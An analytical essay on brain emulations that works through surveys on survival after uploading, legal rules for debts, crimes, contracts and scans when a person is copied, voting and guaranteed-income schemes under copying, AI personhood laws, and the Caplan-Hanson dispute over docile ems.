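The 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. A 2020 repeat of the survey covered a broader group and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues put a similar question to 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival.

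| Who answered | Case | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | Teletransporter | 38% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Teletransporter | 35% | 40% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Uploading | 28% | 54% |
| Biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Emulation | 73% | 23% |

These figures include people who only leaned one way. The first two rows don't show that philosophers changed their minds, because the 2020 figures cover more kinds of department and leave out anyone who skipped the question or didn't know the subject. The gap between teletransporters and uploading in 2020 is more informative. A teletransporter rebuilds a living brain, so someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can believe that people survive teletransporters but not uploading. Answers also varied widely with philosophers' theories of identity. In 2009, those with a psychological view favoured survival by 67%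 to 22%, while those with a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

The practitioners are a small group, and people who expect revival to work are more likely to join the field. A survey of emulations would have a similar bias. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while one of a doubter would be unhappy to learn she was an emulation. If mostly enthusiasts volunteered for scanning, nearly all emulations would say they had survived it, but their answers would only reflect who had volunteered.

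### Ann's student loan

Courts would have to decide cases long before philosophers agreed about identity. In the mailing-list post *Re: The nature of obligation*, the programmer Hal Finney (2002) set identity aside and asked which rules would be most convenient and give everyone the best lives.

Suppose Ann, an em, borrowed $100,000 to train as a contract lawyer. The lender felt safe because she owns a house worth $60,000 and could repay up to $50,000 from her wages. An operator then makes three copies of her. The original keeps the house, and each of the four Anns can repay up to $50,000 from wages if she goes on working. The table shows how much the lender recovers under three rules.

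| Who owes the debt | All four keep working | The original ends at once | The three copies end at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Ann, for all of it | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Every Ann, for a quarter | $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| The original alone | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

Under the first rule, the lender can collect from any of the four, but only $100,000 in total. (If each Ann owed the full amount separately, the lender would be owed $400,000 and would have a reason to pay for more copies.) The rule protects the lender in every column but puts the copies at risk. In Finney's example, a copy wants to go to Mars but can't, because the original might have an accident and leave her with the whole debt. An Ann who pays everything should be able to claim $25,000 from each of the others, but that doesn't help her if they have ended. The original might also take more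 risks because she knows somebody else can pay. Another participant in the same discussion, in a message that Smigrodzki (2002) answered, asked whether this should strengthen the creditors' claim on the surviving copy. The rule therefore gives Ann a reason to make few copies and to monitor them.

Splitting a debt equally between a person and her copies is easy to abuse. Suppose Ann owes $100,000, keeps the house, and makes 999 copies for a day's work. Ann and her copies then owe $100 each. If the copies end that evening owning nothing, the lender loses $99,900. An equal split is fair to the lender only if the property is divided along with the debt and the copies last long enough to pay.

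If only the original is liable for debts, Ann can escape hers by making a copy and then ending herself, as Finney noticed. Courts can already cancel a gift that someone makes to keep property from her creditors, so she couldn't simply give the copy her house. But the copy also has her legal training, which no court can take back. Even if nobody cheats, the three copies can charge less than the original, whose fees have to cover the loan that paid for the training all four of them have. Lenders would probably stop financing training without collateral such as a house.

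Who should owe a debt after the borrower is copied may depend on what the loan paid for. If it paid for training, every copy has that training, so there is a strong case for making them all liable. Making only the original liable works much better for a mortgage, because a house can't be copied and whoever keeps it can repay the loan or lose the house.

In the same discussion, Sandberg (2002) proposed treating a person and her copies as joint owners of a company, which he called a "copyhood". Everyone alive today is a copyhood of one. If one of the Anns died in debt, the others would owe it together, and an Ann who wanted to leave would first have to settle up. Her quarter of the debt is $25,000 and her quarter of the house is worth $15,000, so leaving would cost her $10,000. After that she could go to Mars without worrying about the others. Sandberg thought that in some countries a married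 man who copied himself might have to register a new partnership of three with his copy and his wife. (Whether the copies should each have a vote is a separate question.)

The house needs its own rule, because four people remember buying it. If the original keeps it, someone has to prove which Ann is the original, and the four can't tell from their memories. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, which would help. If the Anns own equal shares, any of them could probably ask a court to order a sale, as co-owners often can today. The copies' attachment to the house would make the dispute bitter, but the four Anns would need to settle who owned it even if none of them cared where they lived, because a buyer has to know whom to pay.

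### A theft before copying, and one after

Suppose Ann steals from a client on Monday, an operator makes three copies of her on Tuesday, and the police come on Wednesday. As with any other debt, the client needs to get his money back only once, but locking up one Ann doesn't restrain the other three.

Suppose Ann steals money, is copied three times, and is then sentenced to four years in prison. If the law divides the sentence equally, each of the four Anns serves one year, and a thief could cut each term to a month by making 47 copies. If only the original goes to prison, three people who remember stealing the money go free. Finney preferred to punish them all, because each arguably shares the guilt and remembers committing the crime. It is hard to say which Ann would deserve to be let off, though punishing all four seems harsh because it means a total of 16 years in prison for a theft that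 would otherwise have carried a four-year sentence.

Replying to him, Corbin (2002) doubted that memory was a good test. A thief might restore herself to a version saved before the crime. Punishing that version would be physically identical to punishing a copy who had never been involved.

Suppose one copy steals the money on Wednesday, having thought of it only that morning. Finney thought it wrong to punish the others. But a thief could plan a crime, copy herself and have one copy commit it, so that the rest would go free. He suggested borrowing from the law of conspiracy, which can require a plan and at least one act to further it. If Ann had bought a forged key on Monday, all four Anns would be guilty of conspiracy, even if only one of them used it.

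Corbin predicted that the law would have to be much harsher and hold all close copies liable, because intentions are too hard to establish and a guilty copy can easily kill herself. He imagined a man with a grudge who makes copies, half aware that one of them may walk into a certain bar and kill his enemy. The man has taken no step that a prosecutor could point to. Corbin also worried about someone who has made many copies for a programming project and realises that losing one hardly matters. He admitted that holding all close copies liable was a little like punishing a whole village for what individual partisans had done.

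His reason is weaker for ems than for people. Hanson points out that archived copies can clarify what someone knew and intended, and that a short-lived copy of a police officer could study private information and report only violations of the law. If an archive from Tuesday contains no plan, the other Anns have good evidence of their innocence. But such a search could severely invade privacy, and a careful thief would try to make sure no archive from that day survived.

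Sandberg's company would pay for any damage its members did. He compared this to holding a firm's owners responsible when part of the firm commits a crime, though he noted that the law doesn't treat a murder by one employee as a crime by the company. This limit seems reasonable, since the innocent Anns could help repay the client without going to prison. Dan Fabulich objected, in a message that Sandberg quotes, that a would-be murderer could make a copy who legally left the group before the killing. The conspiracy rule would apply to that copy if the murderer had already bought the weapon.

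### Signing for people who don't exist yet

Ann could avoid many of these disputes by deciding before she is copied who gets the house, who repays the loan and what work each copy will do. Finney argued that the law has to let her bind a copy from the moment it exists. Otherwise people could escape any contract by copying themselves, and a government would have to either ban copying or accept that nobody could make a binding promise.

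The terms Ann chooses may depend on what she believes about survival. If she thinks only the original will be her, she has a selfish reason to give the original the house and leave the copies with the debt. If she thinks she will survive equally as all four, she has a reason to treat them equally. A lottery held after the copying would reduce the temptation to favor the original, since the original would be no more likely than the others to win the house.

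A copy may later reject the terms she agreed to before she was copied. She can't complain that nobody asked her, as a child could, because she remembers agreeing. People today also have to keep contracts they signed ten years ago and now regret. But under an ordinary contract, the person who does the work is usually the one who benefits. Suppose a firm pays Ann $10,000 for a copy who must work for ten years, earning only enough to cover the cost of running her. The original gets to spend the $10,000, and the copy gets nothing from the bargain she remembers making.

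In most countries, Ann could not have sold herself into slavery, and she could have quit her job or gone bankrupt. If her copies keep the same rights, she can't sign away more of their freedom than her own. The law could also require the firm to pay the $10,000 to the copy. Neither rule is much help to a copy who has agreed to end at five o'clock and changes her mind at four, because a court can't compensate her after she has ended.

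Employers would pay for these protections. A firm that has to finance a copy's hardware may not create her at all if she can leave as soon as she starts work. A loan that she takes with her to her next job would protect the firm and leave her free to quit.

### Who owns the scan?

A company that pays to scan Ann may own the disk that holds the file, but that doesn't necessarily give it the right to run her. The nearest real case may be that of John Moore, whose doctors developed a valuable cell line from his spleen. In 1990 California's Supreme Court ruled that he did not own the cells once they were removed, though he could sue his doctor for not telling him about the plan to use them. If courts treated scans the same way, Ann might have to rely on the consent form she signed. The stakes would be much higher than in Moore's case, because Ann's emulation could ask to be paid for its work.

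If the owner of the file also owned everyone it produced, ems would begin as slaves. Caplan doubts that human control would loosen later, since treating ems better becomes more expensive as the em economy grows. The law could instead let a company own the file but require the consent of the person in it before anyone runs it. Hanson expects ems who can veto copies to feel a stronger sense of owning their existence.

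Having four Anns complicates a veto. An archive from before Tuesday contains the childhood, passwords and legal training of all four. If any one of them may license it, the most careless Ann decides for everybody, and the new copies lower the fees the others can charge. If all four must agree, any one of them can block the others forever. Each could reasonably control archives she made after the split, but even those contain everything the four shared until Tuesday.

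Hanson says that some ems would let anyone copy and run them, but that most would fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. McKenzie and colleagues note that this danger may worry people more if they think an emulation of them would really be them, because they would see the torture of a stolen copy as their own torture.

Suppose a thief steals Ann's file before she has made any copies, and starts 1,000 copies from it. Under an equal split of debts and property, Ann would owe about $100 and own about $60 worth of her house. A debtor with no house would have a good reason to leave her file unlocked. To prevent this, property and debts should pass only to copies that Ann has authorised.

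The stolen copies would still need computers to run on. A court can order a pirate to delete unlicensed software, but deleting these copies would punish the victims. Running them at $20 an hour would cost $175 million a year, more than most thieves could pay. According to *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman thought patents and copyrights might help prevent unlicensed copying of improved emulations, but that the ethical and practical difficulties would be great. Copies who could do legal work might support themselves once freed. Others would have to depend on the public or on Ann, who never agreed to support them.

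### If Ann didn't mind ending

Even if Ann and all her copies had no interest in their own survival, the amount the lender recovers would not change in any column of the table. The house would still need an owner, and the thief's 1,000 copies would still make it unclear who owed what. These problems come from copying itself, and a court could deal with them without asking which Ann was the real one.

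Ann would no longer have a selfish reason to favour the original in a contract, and nobody would need to persuade her that a destructive scan was safe. But prison and the threat of deletion would deter her much less. Smigrodzki argued that punishment should aim to prevent future crimes by influencing the prospective criminal's state of mind. That works only if she cares about what the court can take from her. A fine on her clan might deter her if she cared about its projects. If she cared about nothing the court could take, the court would have to deter the people who decide whether to run her.

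## How could people who can copy themselves vote and share public support?

Under one person, one vote, every copy of a person adds a vote, whereas a debt of $100,000 stays the same size however many copies of the borrower owe it. Suppose 100 ems vote on whether to build a park, with 40 in favour and 60 against. If each of the 40 makes a copy before polling day and the copies vote the same way, the park wins 80 to 60 without anyone having changed their mind.

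The supporters could win 61 to 60 with only 21 copies. If an em costs $20 an hour to run and voting takes an hour, the election costs them $420, and the copies can end or pause afterwards. Their opponents can respond with two copies, and both sides can keep adding more until one runs out of money for hardware. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that "one em one vote works badly". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the voting rule or regulate the making of such minds. A new copy is close to being such a mind because she remembers forming the opinion she is voting on.

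The table shows the same vote under some other rules. The assumptions are that all 100 ems started with equal property and that each supporter has made one copy, except in the row on permits.

| Rule | For | Against | Whose say shrinks most | A way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 80 | 60 | People who can't afford copies | None needed |
| One vote divided among copies | 40 | 60 | Members of large clans | Pass a copy off as somebody new |
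| One vote per clan | 40 | 60 | Minorities within clans | Register part of a clan as a new one |
| Votes after a waiting period | 40, later 80 | 60 | Short-lived copies | Copy early |
| Ten copying permits, all bought by supporters | 50 | 60 | Unlicensed copies | Copy in secret or abroad |
| Votes weighted by speed | 80 | 60 | Humans and slow retirees | Speed up before the count |
| Votes weighted by property | 40 | 60 | People who own little | Borrow property for the day |

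### Sharing one vote

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Each of the 80 supporters then has half a vote, and the park loses. An advantage of this rule is that nobody gains votes by copying in secret, so officials have less reason to search for hidden copies.

People who are never copied gain influence compared with members of large clans. If a firm makes 7,999 copies of Ann, the contract lawyer, each Ann has 1/8,000 of a vote, while an uncopied neighbour has a whole one. That seems fair on the first day, but after ten years in different jobs the Anns may disagree about most things, and it is harder to justify giving the neighbour as much say as all of them together. An enemy could also dilute Ann's vote by stealing her file and running it, so she should have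 to share her vote only with copies she has authorised.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among ems, would apply the same rule to children, keeping the total number of votes constant. Two parents and their five grown children would share two votes. If heirs inherited their parents' votes, an only child of two only children would eventually hold four. Treating copies and children alike would therefore transfer power from large human families to small ones, even though it may sound fair.

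Giving each clan a single vote is different from dividing the vote among its members, because the clan has to agree on how to use it. Suppose 100 clans of ten vote on a park, and each clan votes with its majority. In 40 clans everyone wants the park, and in the other 60 four members want it and six don't. The park loses by 60 clans to 40, although 640 of the 1,000 people support it. If each member had a tenth of a vote instead, the park would win by 64 votes to 36.

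Hanson suggested in 1994 that large families of copies, or clans, could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature. This would work well for a clan whose members mostly agree. But he now expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of em firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and frequent changes of policy. With 1,000 clans voting, any 501 could tax the other 499, who would then try to win over a few clans from the majority.

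### Waiting for a copy to become someone else

Children can't vote until they are 18, by which time many disagree with their parents. Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposed a shorter wait for copies, to give them time to diverge. This would at least stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves the night before an election. Keeping 21 copies idle for 18 years at $20 an hour each would cost about $66 million, but if the copies worked for a living, the original supporters wouldn't have to pay for them.

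Fast ems make any waiting period hard to set. At 1,000 times human speed, an em can live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, so a wait measured in subjective time would hardly delay her. A wait of 18 calendar years would last 18,000 subjective years, far longer than her career, since Hanson expects ems to have to retire within a few subjective centuries. Copies who end after an hour do most of the work in his economy, and they would never vote under either rule.

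Waiting also doesn't guarantee that copies will come to disagree. One participant in the thread pointed out that designers could make ems who didn't diverge, and that competition would favour such ems. Officials could test whether each copy had developed views of her own, but a copy could fake them. Another participant observed that if a government decided how copies must differ from their originals so that they would vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

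Permits have a similar weakness, since whoever issues them can influence elections. Ten permits wouldn't be enough to save the park, but 21 would be if they went to people who want to keep it. If the government sells permits, rich people can buy political power along with workers. The thread also raised the problem of unlicensed copies. If they can vote, the permits have failed, and if they can't, a country may end up with a large population that obeys its laws but has no say in them.

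### Votes for speed or property

Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. One argument for it is that a four-year term lasts 40 subjective years for an em at ten times human speed, so she lives under the winner for longer. The rule also removes any political reason to make copies rather than run faster, because one em at 1,000 times human speed has the same total vote as 1,000 copies at human speed and needs about the same amount of hardware.

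Weighting votes by speed does nothing to stop people from buying votes by paying for faster hardware. If 60 humans opposed a park and 40 supported it, and one supporter then began running at 1,000 times human speed, the supporters would win by 1,039 to 60. Humans would lose nearly all their influence, as would retired ems who run slowly to save money. A participant in *Ideas wanted* objected that the rule would give the rich more power. Another replied that rich people already have many ways to buy influence, and that buying speed might not be the cheapest.

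To prevent ems from speeding up on polling day, officials could count the subjective years each em had lived since the last election. They would then need a reliable record of every machine that could run an em, so the monitoring would have to be intrusive. An employer who controlled an em's speed would also control that em's share of the vote.

Weighting votes by property would need fewer checks on computers. Copying Ann doesn't copy her property, so her clan's voting power stays the same. Company shareholders usually have one vote per share, an existing form of weighted voting that the book Plurality mentions. But ems whose wages barely cover their hardware would own almost nothing, so most workers would have almost no vote. Shareholders accept such a rule because they can sell their shares and leave, but leaving a country is harder.

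Hanson also suggests that some clans and cities might govern themselves through decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a measure passed or failed. Copying gives a bettor no more money, so 21 copies couldn't swing the result as they could in an election. But somebody still has to choose the goal used to judge each measure. If the goal is profit, the park might be rejected even if everyone would enjoy it, and choosing a different goal would bring back the problem of how to count votes.

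### An income for everyone

A guaranteed income fails in much the same way. Suppose a government divides $2 million a year equally among 100 people, giving each $20,000. A human needs $15,000 to live, but hardware is so cheap that an em needs only $2,000. If one em makes 34 copies of himself, everyone's income falls below what a human needs. Further copies can still cover their own costs until there are 1,000 people, each receiving $2,000.

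Shulman and Bostrom describe this problem and add that unequal payments wouldn't necessarily help humans. In this example, $2,000 keeps an em alive for a year and a human for about seven weeks. A government that wanted its money to support as many years of life as possible would give all of it to ems.

Expensive hardware doesn't solve the problem either. At $20 an hour, running an em all year costs about $175,000, far more than the $20,000 income. But the enthusiast could run each copy for one hour a year for $20, then pause him and keep the rest of his income. The government could prevent this by paying about $2.28 for each hour an em runs. Nobody would then make copies for the money until running an em cost less than $2.28 an hour.

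Dividing one person's income among his copies protects everyone else's income. The enthusiast's first 34 copies would reduce his own payment to about $571, while his neighbours would still receive $20,000. But copies who couldn't find work couldn't live on $571. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of anyone they create. At a 5% annual return, a $40,000 bond would cover the $2,000 a year an em needs indefinitely. The enthusiast could then have as many copies as he could afford to support, but a poor em couldn't have any unless somebody lent her the money.

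Hanson points out that redistribution between clans, or families of copies, can also take from the poor. Suppose one clan has 10,000 members with $1,000 each to spare, and another has ten members with $100,000 each. Equalising the clans' totals would take $450 from each member of the first clan and give $450,000 to each member of the second. In 1994 Hanson recommended taxing copies instead of forbidding them, and giving the proceeds to people who lost out. He acknowledged that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

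### How many copies may one person have?

Limits on copying restrict something close to the freedom to have children. To examine such limits, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. They expect that societies would restrict the machine's use, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. If humans would accept such a limit on themselves, applying it to ems wouldn't necessarily be discrimination.

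This is a good test of whether a limit is prejudiced, but it doesn't show what the limit should be. A law could require a bond from anyone, human or em, who creates more than five people in a year. It would affect hardly any humans, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would have to wait an average of 200 subjective years per copy to avoid posting a bond.

A complete ban on copying would be much harsher. Hanson thought in 1994 that early technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain from scratch, so copying might be the only way an em could have descendants. An em might reasonably object to losing that option because somebody else abused it. Firms would also make many copies to get workers, and they have no similar claim to reproductive freedom. Bostrom and Shulman think regulation must prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, since firms and states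 may lack a parent's sympathy for them.

Any limit on copying also depends on the voting rule. If the enthusiast in the guaranteed income example has 900 copies, each with a full vote, the copies can abolish the bond, raise their own payments and tax the human minority to fund them. Dividing votes before the copies exist avoids this. Taking votes away afterwards would require either force or the new majority's consent.

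Shulman and Bostrom hope for a compromise in which very efficient digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. If the economy doubled every 18 months for 30 years, even that 0.01% would be about 100 times today's total output. They think such an agreement would be harder to keep, once humans are outnumbered, than to design. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it.

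They recognise an objection to shaping minds to consent, and answer that a programmer has to give a new AI system some preferences anyway and might be able to avoid inner conflict. Neither answer works well for ems, because an em already has the preferences of the person scanned, and an edit to make her more loyal to humans could conflict with those preferences.

### Standing and counting

Debates about votes for AI often combine two questions. One is whether a being should have any political standing, meaning a claim to help make the laws it lives under. The other is whether an election can work if some voters can copy themselves at will. Ann has a strong case for standing if she remembers voting as a human, understands the ballot and has to obey the result. Shulman and Bostrom say that our duties might differ towards digital minds very unlike ours, but that this doesn't apply to minds very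 similar to ours, such as emulations.

Someone who thinks emulations have no experiences may still deny her standing, but granting it wouldn't help with counting. The park would still win by 80 to 60 even if every philosopher agreed that all 140 voters were conscious and deserved a say. By contrast, election officials could easily count an AI system that nobody could copy, but they might have no reason to give it a vote.

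If moral status and voting power are treated as separate questions, copies can be respected without each getting a full vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a being was created shouldn't affect its moral status, but they would allow limits on the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to make such copying less tempting. An innocent copy could fairly complain that she has a smaller vote because of someone else's crime, although she would still be entitled to protection from harm. Sharing a vote among authorised copies is easier to defend, since the original could know the rule before she agreed to be copied.

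*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the propositions are too conservative and adapt the language of human rights to a world where its concepts won't survive. This objection is weaker for emulated people than for AI systems, because pain, consent and imprisonment would mean much the same to an emulated person as they did before emulation. But it is right about "one person, one vote", because the idea of "one person" fails when people can copy themselves, even if their psychology is entirely human.

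AI systems are harder to count than ems, even when nobody is copying them to win an election. Officials could at least count ems as running minds, each with its own stream of memories. The philosopher Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that AI systems need not be tied to particular hardware and that people can clone or fork them. If one model on one cluster of chips acted as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller would count a hundred individuals, because he counts the relationships and roles that users see. Someone else might count one model, or measure the computation instead.

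Counting roles is reasonable for Shiller's purpose of estimating how many minds might soon deserve attention. It would be a disastrous voting rule, since a company could create a voter by signing up another customer. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, but his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. He includes systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious, so these are not estimates of how many would deserve a vote.

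### Would a ban on AI personhood cover an em?

Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Whether such a law would cover Ann depends on how it defines AI. A definition based on software that performs tasks requiring human intelligence would cover her easily, and one limited to models trained on data probably wouldn't. The definition in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is harder to apply, because it describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. An em drafting a contract for a client might fit this, but an em deciding how to spend her evening might not, unless she counts as the human who defined the objective.

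Escaping a ban wouldn't automatically give Ann a vote. If the scan destroyed her brain, officials would probably issue a death certificate and remove her from the electoral register. She would then need a court or a new law to recognise that she had survived, or to make her a citizen in her own right.

When Caviola and Saad reported their 2025 survey, they knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. The experts they surveyed expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, but limited support for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad had asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. People might support more rights for an em who had been their neighbour, but that support might not last if she and 20 copies of her all came to vote.

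## Which predictions survive if emulations are less human?

An emulated bookkeeper would keep her opinions and sense of humour, but Caplan expects employers to copy docile workers with much less personality. If he is right, some of Hanson's predictions about em society assume people who are more human than the actual ems would be. Others should still hold, because a firm can copy a worker just as easily whether or not she has much personality.

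In 2016 Caplan examined how much of Hanson's book would hold if emulations were less human. His test seems to be the closest published attempt to change the psychology of emulations while keeping their speed and copyability the same.

### Five random pages

Caplan (2016) first estimated that at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong if people copied the most "robot-like" humans and treated them as slaves. Hanson, in *My Questions For Bryan*, replied that he couldn't see how most of the details depended on docility, at least within the usual human range. He gave the examples of low wages, fast growth, career length, city size, delays in virtual meetings, short-lived copies, and the ease of training a few ems and copying them. He also challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

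In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the parts of the book on economics, organisation and sociology. He quoted 23 passages and commented on each.

He accepted that an em economy would replace inefficient firms faster, though he took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. He agreed that a firm could copy a productive team whole and quickly displace its rivals, and that few humans could earn wages competing with ems. He also agreed that humans could live like retirees in the em world, but only because robot-like ems wouldn't rob them.

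Caplan rejected most of what Hanson says about the ems' social lives. He saw no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, because he thought they would belong to their human owners' teams and identify with their owners' interests. Hanson had suggested that ems, who never fall physically ill, might plead temporary mental illness to get out of social obligations. Caplan answered that robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses for anything. He concluded that Hanson was about 80% wrong, though he admitted he didn't quite know how to score the exercise.

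### How 80% became 63%

In his recount for Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four passages and counted 12 rejections among 19 claims, or 63%. Caplan had said he couldn't judge one of the four, another depended on the meaning of "participate", and Hanson thought Caplan had misread the other two.

Caplan didn't explain his 80%, but a simple count gives 79%. He called three passages very vague but "ok", and needed more background to understand a fourth. If we leave out those four and count everything else he disputed as wrong, Hanson is wrong on 15 of 19. Hanson counted the three vague passages as agreements. Much of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from how vague or misread sentences were counted, which isn't evidence about ems.

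Hanson also says that he would be only 31% wrong without the six objections that depend on ems being robot-like. That figure is too low. Caplan accepts the claim about retirees only for robot-like ems, and expects human-like ones to turn on humanity within a year or two. He also had a second objection to the claim about excuses, that ems might well have something like illness because Hanson himself expects software to decay with age. Counting these two objections raises the total to 8 of 19, or 42%.

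These percentages are all rough. If the 19 claims were a random sample, a score of 63% would be compatible with a true figure from about 40% to 80%. The real uncertainty is greater, because claims on the same page tend to share a topic. For example, four of the 12 rejections came from page 304, which is mostly about identity. The test also left out three of the book's six parts, including the one on physics, where speed and hardware matter most. Hanson counted about 35 claims on the five pages and didn't know how Caplan had chosen his 23 passages.

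Caplan was also marking a book he had already judged at least 90% wrong, although his score came out lower than his forecast, which counts in his favour. A bigger problem is that he and Hanson used different standards. Hanson wanted critics to accept his premises and ask whether each prediction followed from widely accepted academic theory. Caplan replied that no standard theory covers which people would be emulated, and judged the passages by his own expectations.

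### Docile, or merely owned?

Caplan's ems are docile, and they also belong to humans and own nothing. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he links these two changes because he thinks docile slaves are more profitable. Combining them is reasonable in a forecast, but it makes it hard to tell which change makes a prediction fail.

Comparing two hypothetical bookkeepers helps separate ownership from docility. A firm owns the first, who has an ordinary temperament. The second is unusually docile but keeps her wages and can quit whenever she likes. The table applies both cases to the 12 claims that Caplan rejected. Neither Caplan nor Hanson scored the claims this way, and another judge could easily score two or three of them differently.

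| Claim that Caplan rejected | Ordinary but owned | Docile but free | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims about small innovations, computer security and city life | Unaffected | Unaffected | Objections that apply to any em |
| A clan that supplies a mass labour market must be large | Holds | Holds | Arithmetic |
| Each clan keeps a recognisable look | Holds | Holds | An owner would want a brand too |
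| Less product variety helps innovations spread | Doubtful | Holds | Who has money to spend |
| The human share of wealth shrinks | Fails | Holds | Whether ems can save |
| Knowing that the clan planned for it comforts an em in bad times | Fails | Weaker | Who plans, and whether she is upset |
| Clans discourage open disagreement | Fails | Weaker | Who is in charge, and whether copies argue |
| Members of large clans feel secure in a shared identity | Holds | Weaker | Personality |
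| Ems find new excuses to avoid obligations | Holds | Fails | Willingness to shirk |

Even if we count every weakened or doubtful claim as defeated, docility alone defeats only four of Hanson's 19 claims (21%). Ownership alone also defeats four, including two of the same claims. Together, the two defeat six claims (32%), which is half of the rejections in Hanson's count.

Copies of one person make up a clan whether or not they organise. The claim about clan size can therefore hold even if Caplan, who rejected it, was right to doubt that ems would organise themselves into clans. If a market employs a million bookkeepers and copies of one woman fill a quarter of the posts, there must be at least 250,000 of her, whatever her temperament or legal status.

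Docility and ownership can have opposite effects on the same prediction. A free, docile bookkeeper who worked long hours and spent little would save more than an ordinary one, so the human share of wealth would shrink faster. In Caplan's scenario, humans keep 100% of the wealth only because ems can't own any. Hanson points out that control over a worker's pain, actions and income are separate property rights, and the prediction about wealth depends only on the right to income. Docility would weaken the prediction that ems make excuses, but ownership would strengthen it, because a worker who can't quit has more reason than a free one to pretend to be ill.

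In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson used the link between docility and ownership to argue, against Caplan, that most ems wouldn't be slaves. If owners needed extreme docility, he reasoned, rebellions must be frequent and expensive, and if they got it, their workers would be bad at jobs that need initiative or persuasion. Either way, free workers would have an advantage over slaves. His argument is less convincing when workers can be copied, because an owner choosing between two equally good bookkeepers needs only a slight reason to pick the docile one, and can then fill every post with copies of her.

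### Objections that have nothing to do with docility

The four claims in the table's top row would be no more or less plausible if ems were free and had ordinary personalities. Caplan said that Hanson's reasoning sometimes seemed shaky even given Hanson's premises.

Hanson expects innovation among emulations to come mostly from many small improvements made on the job, as it has in the past. Caplan asked why that pattern wouldn't reverse if so many innovators were copies of the same few people. Hanson said he had no idea what Caplan was thinking. Caplan may have meant that similar minds would have the same ideas, but small improvements often depend on where someone works. If one copy of a bookkeeper kept accounts for a bakery and another for a shipyard, they would notice different problems.

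Caplan also asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems the way germs trouble us. Hanson pointed to operating systems with a core that programmers can prove secure. Caplan's doubt still seems reasonable, because a proof about the software doesn't stop a colleague from tricking an em into revealing a password.

He didn't see what urban concentration would mean for virtual beings, and he noted that telecommuting had done little to enlarge human cities. Hanson answered that virtual reality would be a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only where signal delays were short, and that perhaps 20% of ems would also do physical work. These are good reasons for ems who need to talk to live close together, but they don't show how much ems would gain from talking. According to a comment on *My Questions For Bryan*, an economist who reviewed the book on Amazon made the same complaint.

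Hanson was largely right about his list of examples. The five pages touched on wages, growth and city size, and none of those claims failed because of docility. Career length, short-lived copies and shared training weren't tested there, but a docile emulation could share its training with copies as well as any other could.

His qualification about the usual human range matters, though. Overcoming Bias gives his evidence that the range is wide. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. Caplan expects most ems to have "little human personality", which is a much bigger change than working long hours. If he meant that literally, the claims marked "weaker" in the table would probably fail, but those marked "holds" would survive.

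Hanson's ems may also be too sensible. Computational Complexity (2016), a blog whose author has written a paper with Hanson on prediction markets, objects that Hanson expects ems to be more rational than humans usually are. A clan might do best to let a betting market decide whether to train 500 tax lawyers, but if its members are ordinary people, they might follow whoever argues loudest. For predictions like this to hold, the ems would have to be less human than the people scanned, or at least better disciplined.

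### Are ems and other AI nearly the same?

On Econlib, Caplan concludes from ems' docility that Hanson greatly overstates the difference between ems and other kinds of human-level AI. In a later summary, he calls the difference "modest" because employers would choose robot-like people to emulate. He also calls talk of ems' love lives and religion silly.

Predictions about wages and training costs may well change little if emulations are less human, because they don't depend on emulations being docile. Copies of a moody, argumentative lawyer would also lower legal fees, as long as they did the work.

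Love and religion are different, because choosing a docile person doesn't remove her other traits. An employer who scans a bookkeeper for her patience also gets her faith and her memories of her husband, and Caplan's argument gives no reason to think she would stop believing in God. Hanson goes further and expects ems to be married and religious more often than people today, since productive people tend to be. That inference is weaker, because married people may be more productive for reasons unrelated to marriage, and a firm would also need hardware to run the spouse.

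Caplan's belief that humans would be safe with robot-like ems but not with human-like ones is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the difference is modest. Humans' safety, the most important outcome for them, therefore depends on employers choosing the right people to copy. Employers could make a million copies of an ambitious man who seemed docile in his interview before anyone noticed the mistake. Caplan also assumes that AI built without a human brain would be obedient.

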